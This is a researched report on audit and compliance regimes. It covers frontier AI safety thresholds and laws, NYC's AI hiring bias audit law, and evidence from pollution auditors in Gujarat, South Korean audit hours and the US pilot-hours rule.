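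When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With four stages, raising the chance at each from 80 to 90 per cent raises the attack's chance of success from 41 to 66 per cent, which increases the expected harm by 60 per cent. A company that reports its model's progress on each stage separately could make this increase look small.

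The proposal would hold every company to the same minimum, measured in the same way, and let any company adopt a stricter threshold. Its main benefit is that an auditor could see which assumption two companies disagree about. Its weakness is the quality of those assumptions, which Anterola and colleagues describe as illustrative estimates. They start from worldwide losses to cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. They rely on a simulated attack on a company network to measure the model's abilities. This is another benchmark, with the usual problem that success in a test range may not carry over to a defended system.

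For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. For the automation of AI research, they suggest measuring whether a model speeds up progress beyond the earlier trend. METR's review of Anthropic shows how uncertain that measurement can be. A common scale would make companies' thresholds easier to compare, but making them accurate would take much longer. No authority yet has the power to impose such a scale, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how several American states are already copying the requirement to publish a plan.

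### The White House accord

The US government has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "Super Intelligence". The 308-word accord commits the companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work, the Associated Press reported. The White House didn't directly answer when the AP asked how it would check that the companies complied.

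The accord names no test that a model must pass before release, though even a one-sentence agreement could include one. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, contrasted the accord with the voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden, which had specific guidelines for testing and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

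Supporters of the accord can point out that it commits six rival companies at once, which Anthropic said was missing when it gave up its own pledge. But a shared promise solves a collective action problem only if each company can see whether the others are keeping it, and the accord provides no common threshold or report that would let them check.

It might still gain some legal force, because a company that advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it may be deceiving its customers. That is part of what Bonta alleges against OpenAI. The FTC can bring similar cases under federal law, and it announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies after the signing. But a prosecutor would first have to show that a company's statement was false, and it is much easier to disprove a claim of 20 days' testing than a claim of "robust internal controls".

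## New York City's bias audit law

Frontier developers mostly write their own safety reports, but New York City requires figures from an outside auditor for some hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

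### Who decides which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached in another way.

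These conditions depend on how an employer uses the software, which outsiders can't see. Suppose two firms use the same program to score applicants. One gives the score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent, and the other does the reverse. Only the first firm needs an audit, although a low score could keep an applicant from getting the job at either. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out that each employer decides for itself whether it meets the conditions, and that the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge the decision. A firm that wants to avoid an audit can change the weights or describe its process differently.

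The law also imposes duties only on employers, who usually lease the tools from software vendors. The city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere, and neither the employer nor its auditor can normally see the vendor's code or training data.

### What the audit measures

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two, and compares the rates:

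impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is

30% / 40% = 0.75

For a tool that scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

American regulators and courts have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 would normally justify a closer look, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, and under the city's guidance it need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But other laws still apply. In December 2025 New York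 State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A low published ratio could therefore help a rejected applicant sue.

The impact ratio is only a partial measure of fair hiring. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, although it would be useless for finding good employees. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

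Auditors have a lot of freedom in how they reach the figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor, or whoever sets professional standards, to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can leave out data from certain periods if the published summary discloses this.

The rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Small groups produce unreliable ratios. If 15 of 1,000 applicants belong to one group, and an unbiased tool passes about 40 per cent of everyone, chance alone would put that group's ratio below 0.8 about 22 per cent of the time. But because the cut-off is a percentage rather than a number of people, an auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,500, which is easily large enough for a reliable ratio.

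#### How pooled data can hide a low ratio

An employer may use an audit that pools data from several employers with the same tool, as long as its own data are in the pool. In this invented example, three employers pool their data:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.95 |
| B | 120 of 300 (40%) | 114 of 300 (38%) | 0.95 |
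| C | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 364 of 1,000 (36.4%) | 0.91 |

If employer C posts only the pooled figure, a woman applying there will see 0.91 and have no way to learn that C's own ratio is 0.75.

Pooling can even produce a passing ratio when every employer in the pool has a ratio below 0.8. Suppose one employer selects 50 per cent of 400 men and 35 per cent of 600 women, and another selects 20 per cent of 600 men and 14 per cent of 400 women. The ratio is 0.70 at both. Together they select 320 of 1,000 men and 266 of 1,000 women, which gives 0.83. The pooled ratio is higher because a larger share of the women than of the men applied to the employer with the higher selection rates.

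Pooling is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio. An auditor could keep that benefit and remove most of the problem by reporting the employer's own ratio next to the pooled one whenever the employer has enough applicants.

### Searching 391 employers for audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, made up largely of firms that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. They trained 155 students to spend up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked everything the students found, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation taking part in the study, emailed the employers to ask what the search had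 missed.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The list included employers that an earlier search had found to have published audits, so 5 per cent is probably too high for firms of this kind. The count of notices may be too low, because the law lets employers send them by email or post and the students didn't submit applications. The sample also provides little evidence about shops, warehouses and other employers that rarely recruit at Cornell.

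Some of the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit are breaking the law and others aren't, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't meet the law's definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that it is withholding to avoid a lawsuit, or one that it posted where the students didn't look.

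The 18 audits don't show the compliance rate, because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. If 30 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the rate would be 60 per cent, but if 300 did, it would be 6 per cent. Asking the employers didn't settle this, because only 26 replied and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. Another said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This is one of the few documented changes in behaviour, although nobody knows whether it made that company's hiring fairer.

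Some employers shared the same report, so the 18 audits included only 13 distinct ones, which contained 386 impact ratios. Only nine ratios were below 0.8. The tools may really produce such similar results across groups, but selective publication could create the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission an audit, 25 of them get a ratio below 0.8, and 20 of those 25 do not publish. The public would see 5 low results among 80, or 6 per cent instead of 25. Wright and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they also mention possible measurement error. Because the 386 ratios come from only 13 reports, they are weaker evidence than the same number drawn from many reports would be.

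### How the city looked for violations

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but according to the Comptroller it used neither.

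The 17 are only potential violations, and several may belong to one company, so they don't show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. A more serious limitation is that the department took the companies from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Its review could therefore find bad audits, but not employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

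Otherwise, the department waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this system by calling 311, the city's public information line, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that this was 9 of 12 calls and that there were two real complaints in two years.

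If those figures are right, misdirected calls don't explain why there were so few complaints. Even if three quarters of all complaints were misdirected, two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. More likely, applicants didn't know they had anything to complain about. An applicant normally learns about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that ignores the law completely is the least likely to attract a complaint.

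Employers therefore have little incentive to publish. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the city detects one violation in 17, as it did among the published audits, the expected fine is at most about $32,000 a year, and lower for an employer that publishes nothing. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine. A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer with a low ratio to keep it private.

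The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. This is weak evidence of compliance, since the department had received few complaints and had looked only at companies that published. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the city's technical experts, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it left the biggest gap open by declining to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

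The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. The department also issued a warning about algorithms that harm consumers or workers. Its largest settlement so far, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay, not hiring software. Data scientists could check published audits much better than the department did before 2025, but they would still need a way to identify employers that publish nothing.

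#### What auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the new auditing business and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation whose staff worked on the study, found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. Others may have paid for audits and kept them private. But if the published audits are a guide to demand, there was too little work to support many specialist firms, and an auditor with few possible clients has more reason to keep each of them happy.

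The law did produce some new public information. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on both the interviews and the survey of employers, saw its main value as a lesson for later laws. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes him as saying in an interview, "We now know more of the failure points."

### Later designs

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant.

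A developer has much less room to decide that the Illinois law doesn't apply than a New York employer has under the city's law. Skadden writes that the Illinois law generally follows those of California and New York State, which identify large developers mainly by training compute and revenue. A company can dispute either figure, but an investigator can check both against computing records and accounts. No comparable record shows how much weight a hiring manager gave to a score. Only a handful of developers are large enough to be covered, so a missing audit would also be obvious.

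Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflict-of-interest checks and publication of the audit reports. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system, with monthly updates for employees who use it and quarterly summaries for directors. This system should work better than New York City's reliance on complaints from applicants, because employees can see what a company does.

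But an Illinois audit still has no pass mark for safety, because developers write the safety plans they have to follow. Developers also choose and pay their auditors.

California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors can sell or conduct the audits it covers. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements, and the public can report misconduct. The state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Richard Ramos reports that the governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems. A register makes it easier to hold careless auditors to account, but it doesn't require any company to commission an audit.

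Legislators weakened the independence rules before passing the bill. The versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while taking part in the audit. It also adds a general ban on audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That ban could cover more situations than a 12-month limit, but it is harder to check because someone has to judge each case.

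In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious design, in which auditors would examine a company's whole approach to safety and security, including models it uses only internally, with deep access to confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves, because audits differ so much in depth. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, which like level 3 is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

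Such a scale would have been useful in New York City, where the published ratio could be the same whether an auditor relied on a vendor's figures or tested the tool independently. But companies could advertise their level while doing only the minimum needed to reach it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming those the company prefers, and to protect the criteria from gaming.

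They also object to treating an audit as valid for a fixed period. A finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A New York employer's audit remains valid for a year, even if the vendor updates the tool the day after the audit.

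To check the auditors, the paper proposes a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. The Comptroller's review is a good argument for such a body, because the 17 potential violations were found only when someone examined the audits a second time. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI companies and would gain from a larger market, though a body that could revoke their accreditation would also constrain them.

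Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit. Field experiments with pollution auditors support this concern about dependence.

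## Pollution auditors, audit hours and pilot hours

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to change the audit rules for about half of a group of factories, chosen at random, and then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution. South Korea's standard hours for company audits and the American requirement of 1,500 flight hours for airline pilots are both quotas of hours, like those that people propose for testing AI. They provide weaker evidence, because nobody assigned companies or pilots to the new rules at random.

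### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

Since 1996 Gujarat has required a yearly environmental audit of plants likely to pollute heavily. Normally the plant picks and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take samples of waste water and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with technical degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

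Prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Among plants outside the new scheme that disclosed what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees. Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some of the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers asked a court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them, but they lost.

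### Random assignment, central payment and back-checks

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants were under new rules, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid that auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods.

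Even a modest 20 per cent rate of back-checks will probably check at least one visit by an auditor who invents readings repeatedly. If the auditor invents them for ten visits, and each visit is independently selected for checking, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent.

In the second year the fund also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

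error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged these errors separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in this formula, an auditor could in theory have offset a reading that was too low with another that was too high.

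### False reports

The false reporting is easiest to see for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows how many readings near the end of the second year were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it.

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and paying their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
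| Under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditors, only 7 per cent of the auditors' readings were above the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the back-checks. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the back-checks did not, so the researchers could conclude that auditors had made up the numbers. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

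The false reports hid good performance as well as bad. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Documenting a very low reading takes proper sampling, and it was cheaper to write down a figure just below the limit.

Across all the pollutants, about 56 per cent of back-check readings at plants under the normal system met the legal limit, but auditors reported a compliance rate 29 percentage points higher. The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

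Part of the gap may have arisen because auditors made appointments and back-checkers did not. A plant could have run its filters on the day of the audit and turned them off afterwards, in which case even an honest auditor would have reported less pollution than a back-checker. But auditors also made appointments at plants under the new rules, where the gap was much smaller.

### Actual pollution

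About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. To isolate the effect of the audit rules, they left out plants that were also in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the estimated fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

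At plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic matter in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203. This effect, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations, would lower the average by about 61 milligrams per litre to 130, still more than four times the legal limit of 30.

The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This is partly because the largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, many of which remained above the limit. A regulator that looked only at the compliance rate would have missed most of the improvement.

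Auditors' reports would have been even more misleading. Auditors reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others because they had become more honest, although actual pollution was lower. Someone without the independent measurements might have concluded that the reform had increased pollution.

The dirtiest plants risked the most if auditors reported their pollution honestly. The board responded with a closure warning or a power cut in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent when they found pollution above 10 times the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board cut off electricity or water at about one plant in ten.

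The average reduction depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since the same plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The effect remains statistically significant with the cap, so the evidence that pollution fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

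### Which changes worked

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately and every plant under the new rules received all of them. There is also reason to think the changes depended on one another. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

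Accuracy pay is a partial exception, because it started a year later than the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, but rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest. The evidence is weaker than that from the main experiment, because something else could have changed at those plants at the start of the year.

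The researchers also found tentative evidence that, once they began back-checking plants outside the new scheme, audit firms whose clients had recently received such a visit reported more accurately at those plants. Auditors may have realised that somebody could now check their previously unchecked work.

The results rule out the possibility that the new scheme just attracted more honest audit firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm's work under the two systems gave about the same result, so the same firms were more truthful where the new rules applied.

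Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but caution that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Gujarat's pollution board later issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*.

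### More inspections or better targets

A separate experiment tested whether the board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report doubling the inspection rate at some plants and requiring the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose. When the board chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers built a mathematical model of these choices to simulate different policies. In the simulations, the board's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

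For example, suppose 10 of 100 plants pollute so heavily that the board would punish them. With 20 random inspections, the board can expect to catch two of them. If it can identify likely offenders and uses half of the inspections on them, it might catch all ten. Doubling the number of random inspections would raise the expected catch only from two to four.

The threefold advantage comes from a model, so it is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits. Discretion helps only if the regulator has useful information and wants to find the worst offenders. An official who takes bribes could use that discretion to leave them alone. Even in Gujarat, the board's information about pollution was poor, and the researchers found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

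Assigning auditors at random worked well because it stopped plants from choosing a friendly one, but choosing plants to inspect at random worked badly because it ignored what the board knew about them. A regulator could therefore use its judgement to choose which plants to inspect and then assign inspectors to them at random.

### South Korea's standard audit hours

South Korea tried to improve company audits by requiring auditors to spend more time on them. In 2015 investigators uncovered accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. Officials thought auditors were spending too few hours on each audit, and a reform that took effect in November 2018 included standard audit hours.

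*The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* (2022) explains that the accountants' professional body divides companies into 11 groups by features such as size and stock-market listing, and sets required audit hours according to these and other factors. The smallest companies are exempt. In the first year, the required hours had to be at least the previous year's actual hours and at most 30 per cent above them, or 50 per cent for the largest companies. An auditor who falls short may face sanctions, such as the authorities choosing an auditor for the company. The lower limit makes it hard for an auditor who finds a faster method to use it to cut hours.

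The study cites a definition of audit quality by the accounting researcher DeAngelo that makes clear what such a rule can achieve:

audit quality = probability of finding a violation × probability of reporting it once found

Suppose an auditor finds half of all violations and reports 40 per cent of those, so 20 per cent of all violations reach the public. If longer audits raise the share found to 70 per cent, 28 per cent will reach the public. If auditors instead become more independent and report 90 per cent of what they find, 45 per cent will reach the public without any extra audit time. An hours rule mainly affects how many violations auditors find, while Gujarat's reforms also gave auditors a reason to report them.

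#### Hours and fees

Korean Accounting Association research covering 13,526 companies found that the average audit took 1,526.9 hours from 2014 to 2018 and 2,049.8 from 2019 to 2021, an increase of 34 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. Fees rose faster, and listed companies paid 82 per cent more on average in 2020 than in 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*.

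Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, found the same pattern in 12,970 yearly observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They adjusted for differences such as company size, debt and losses. If their figures are changes in natural logarithms, the usual form for such data, hours rose by about 37 per cent and fees by about 68 per cent, so each hour cost about 23 per cent more. Yoon and Chung think auditors charged extra because the reform had increased their legal liability.

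#### Whether the audits got better

Measuring quality is harder. The 2022 study used discretionary accruals, a common sign that managers may be manipulating profits. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and its cash flow. Some are normal, such as sales for which customers haven't yet paid. Researchers use a statistical model to predict the normal amount and treat the remainder as discretionary:

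discretionary accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals

If a company reports a profit of 100 and operating cash flow of 70, its accruals are 30. If the model predicts accruals of 22 for a company like this, the other 8 are discretionary. A large discretionary amount, positive or negative, counts as a sign of lower quality, since managers may want to understate profits as well as inflate them.

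By this measure, audit quality improved after the standard hours began, and it improved more where hours had risen more. The benefit of extra hours was greater where auditors did more of their work during quarterly or half-yearly reviews, perhaps because this left them less rushed at the end of the year. Giving senior auditors a larger share of the hours did not increase the benefit.

Discretionary accruals are themselves a proxy. They include anything unusual about a company that the statistical model doesn't capture. Managers can also raise profits without changing discretionary accruals, for example by cutting useful research. Smaller discretionary accruals are consistent with better auditing, but don't show directly that auditors caught more fraud.

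Yoon and Chung found that restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, became more common after the reform. This could mean that accounts were getting worse or that auditors were finding more old mistakes. Yoon and Chung favour the second explanation, partly because investors began to see restatements as less of a bad sign. Before the reform, share values followed reported earnings less closely at companies that had restated their accounts. This effect weakened after the reform, especially where auditors had put in more effort.

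They also estimated that longer hours accounted for 44 per cent of the increase in restatements, and higher fees for 91 per cent. These percentages come from separate calculations with different measures of audit effort, so adding them would be meaningless. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an auditor who discovers an error has to spend more time investigating it.

Newspaper accounts of the Korean Accounting Association's research appear to disagree. One says the link between hours and audit quality had become stronger, while Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* says the research found no clear improvement in quality. These could both be true if companies with longer audits have better accounts than those with shorter ones, and this difference has grown while average quality has stayed the same.

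The larger problem for all these studies is that the hours rule was part of a wider reform, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the rule. The reform also increased penalties for fraud and had the authorities periodically choose companies' auditors. Auditors chosen this way depend less on their clients and have no reason to protect an earlier auditor's work. At the same time, auditors had to start auditing the largest companies' internal financial controls, which they had previously only reviewed. This alone added 40 per cent to the standard hours for those companies.

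#### The earlier voluntary figures

South Korea had already tried a softer approach from 2011 to 2014, when the accountants' body gave auditors the average hours for companies of each size and industry but set no penalties for falling short. The 2022 study summarises two papers on the results. In the first, Park and Cho found that hours rose most at companies whose auditors had worked less than the average, and that discretionary accruals fell.

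In the second study, Shin and Jeong found that auditors who had been working longer than the average reduced their hours every year. This shows how a published average can reduce the effort of those who were doing more. Extra time was associated with smaller discretionary accruals at companies with below-average audit hours, but not significantly at those above the average, which suggests that additional hours bring less benefit once an audit is reasonably thorough.

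Park and Kwak (2018), in *Analysis of the Effect of Average Audit Hours Provided by KICPA*, found that giving auditors the average hours, from which they can at least learn what others expect, had an important influence on them. Publicly disclosing the hours they had worked had no significant effect.

### The 1,500 hours for American pilots

The American rule for airline pilots followed a crash in February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and came down near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Investigators found that the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. Families of the victims campaigned for better training and stricter qualifications, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that led to the new minimum.

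Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has generally required 1,500 flight hours to become a first officer, the second pilot in an airliner. Before that, 250 could be enough. The FAA allows lower totals for some pilots, including 750 hours for those trained by the military and 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation degree programs. These exceptions imply that an hour of one kind of experience can be worth more than an hour of another.

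Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours at the time of the crash, so critics say the rule would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. Supporters answer that it would have delayed the captain's start at an airline, because he had only a little over 600 hours when Colgan hired him. That is true, but more flying in other aircraft would not necessarily have taught him to handle a stall in an airliner.

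#### How pilots collect the hours

Many pilots reach the minimum by teaching beginners in small, single-engine aircraft. Others tow advertising banners, carry skydivers or fly aerial surveys. A pilot who starts with 250 hours and flies 70 a month needs about 18 months to reach 1,500. Instructors learn to make decisions and correct other people's mistakes, which is useful in any cockpit. But much of this flying is in good weather near the same airfield, without a second professional pilot or the automated systems of a jet.

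The FAA limits this substitution by requiring some hours of particular kinds. For the full licence, these include 500 hours of cross-country flying, 100 at night and 75 using instruments. Pilots must also take a course on stalls and other airline hazards, with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. The simulator sessions may be among the most relevant preparation, although they take less time than a week or two of instructing.

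#### Whether hours predict performance

The best-known American evidence is the Pilot Source Study, a series by aviation researchers at several universities. Its first report, in 2010, used airline training records for more than 2,000 pilots hired by six regional airlines from 2005 to 2009. Pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours did better than those with more. Qualified flight instructors and graduates of accredited aviation programmes also did well. A later report found that pilots hired after the rule took effect had more hours than earlier recruits but needed extra training more often.

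These results don't show that flying more makes pilots worse, because airlines may hire the stronger pilots first. Suppose 50 strong pilots and 50 weak ones reach 700 hours, and airlines immediately hire 40 of the strong and 10 of the weak. The other 50 keep flying elsewhere until an airline short of staff hires them at 2,000 hours. Then 80 per cent of the recruits with 700 hours will be strong, compared with 20 per cent of those with 2,000, even if the extra flying harmed nobody. Airlines were also hiring heavily in the years after 2013, so they may have accepted weaker applicants than before.

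Training performance is also a proxy. A pilot who passes quickly may be good at exams and simulators, but airlines care most about rare emergencies, on which there is little data. Some of the researchers also work at universities whose graduates benefit from the lower minimum. Still, if 1,500 hours were a strong sign of readiness, pilots with more hours than that ought to find airline training easier.

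When the FAA issued the rule in 2013, it said in its economic analysis that it could find no measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. It adopted the minimum because Congress had required it.

#### The safety record

The rule's defenders, including the largest American pilots' union and families of the Colgan victims, point out that fatal crashes of American passenger airlines were fairly regular before 2009 and then almost stopped. Only two passengers died in accidents on these airlines between the Colgan crash and January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. Defenders also argue that flying alone and making difficult decisions gives pilots judgement that a simulator can't provide.

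The timing weakens the argument from the safety record. More than four years passed between the Colgan crash and the start of the rule, and in that time no passenger died in a crash of an American airline that the rule would cover. The improvement therefore began under the old minimum. The 2010 law also led to new limits on pilot fatigue, better stall training and better checks of pilots' records, so, as in South Korea, nobody can isolate the effect of the hours.

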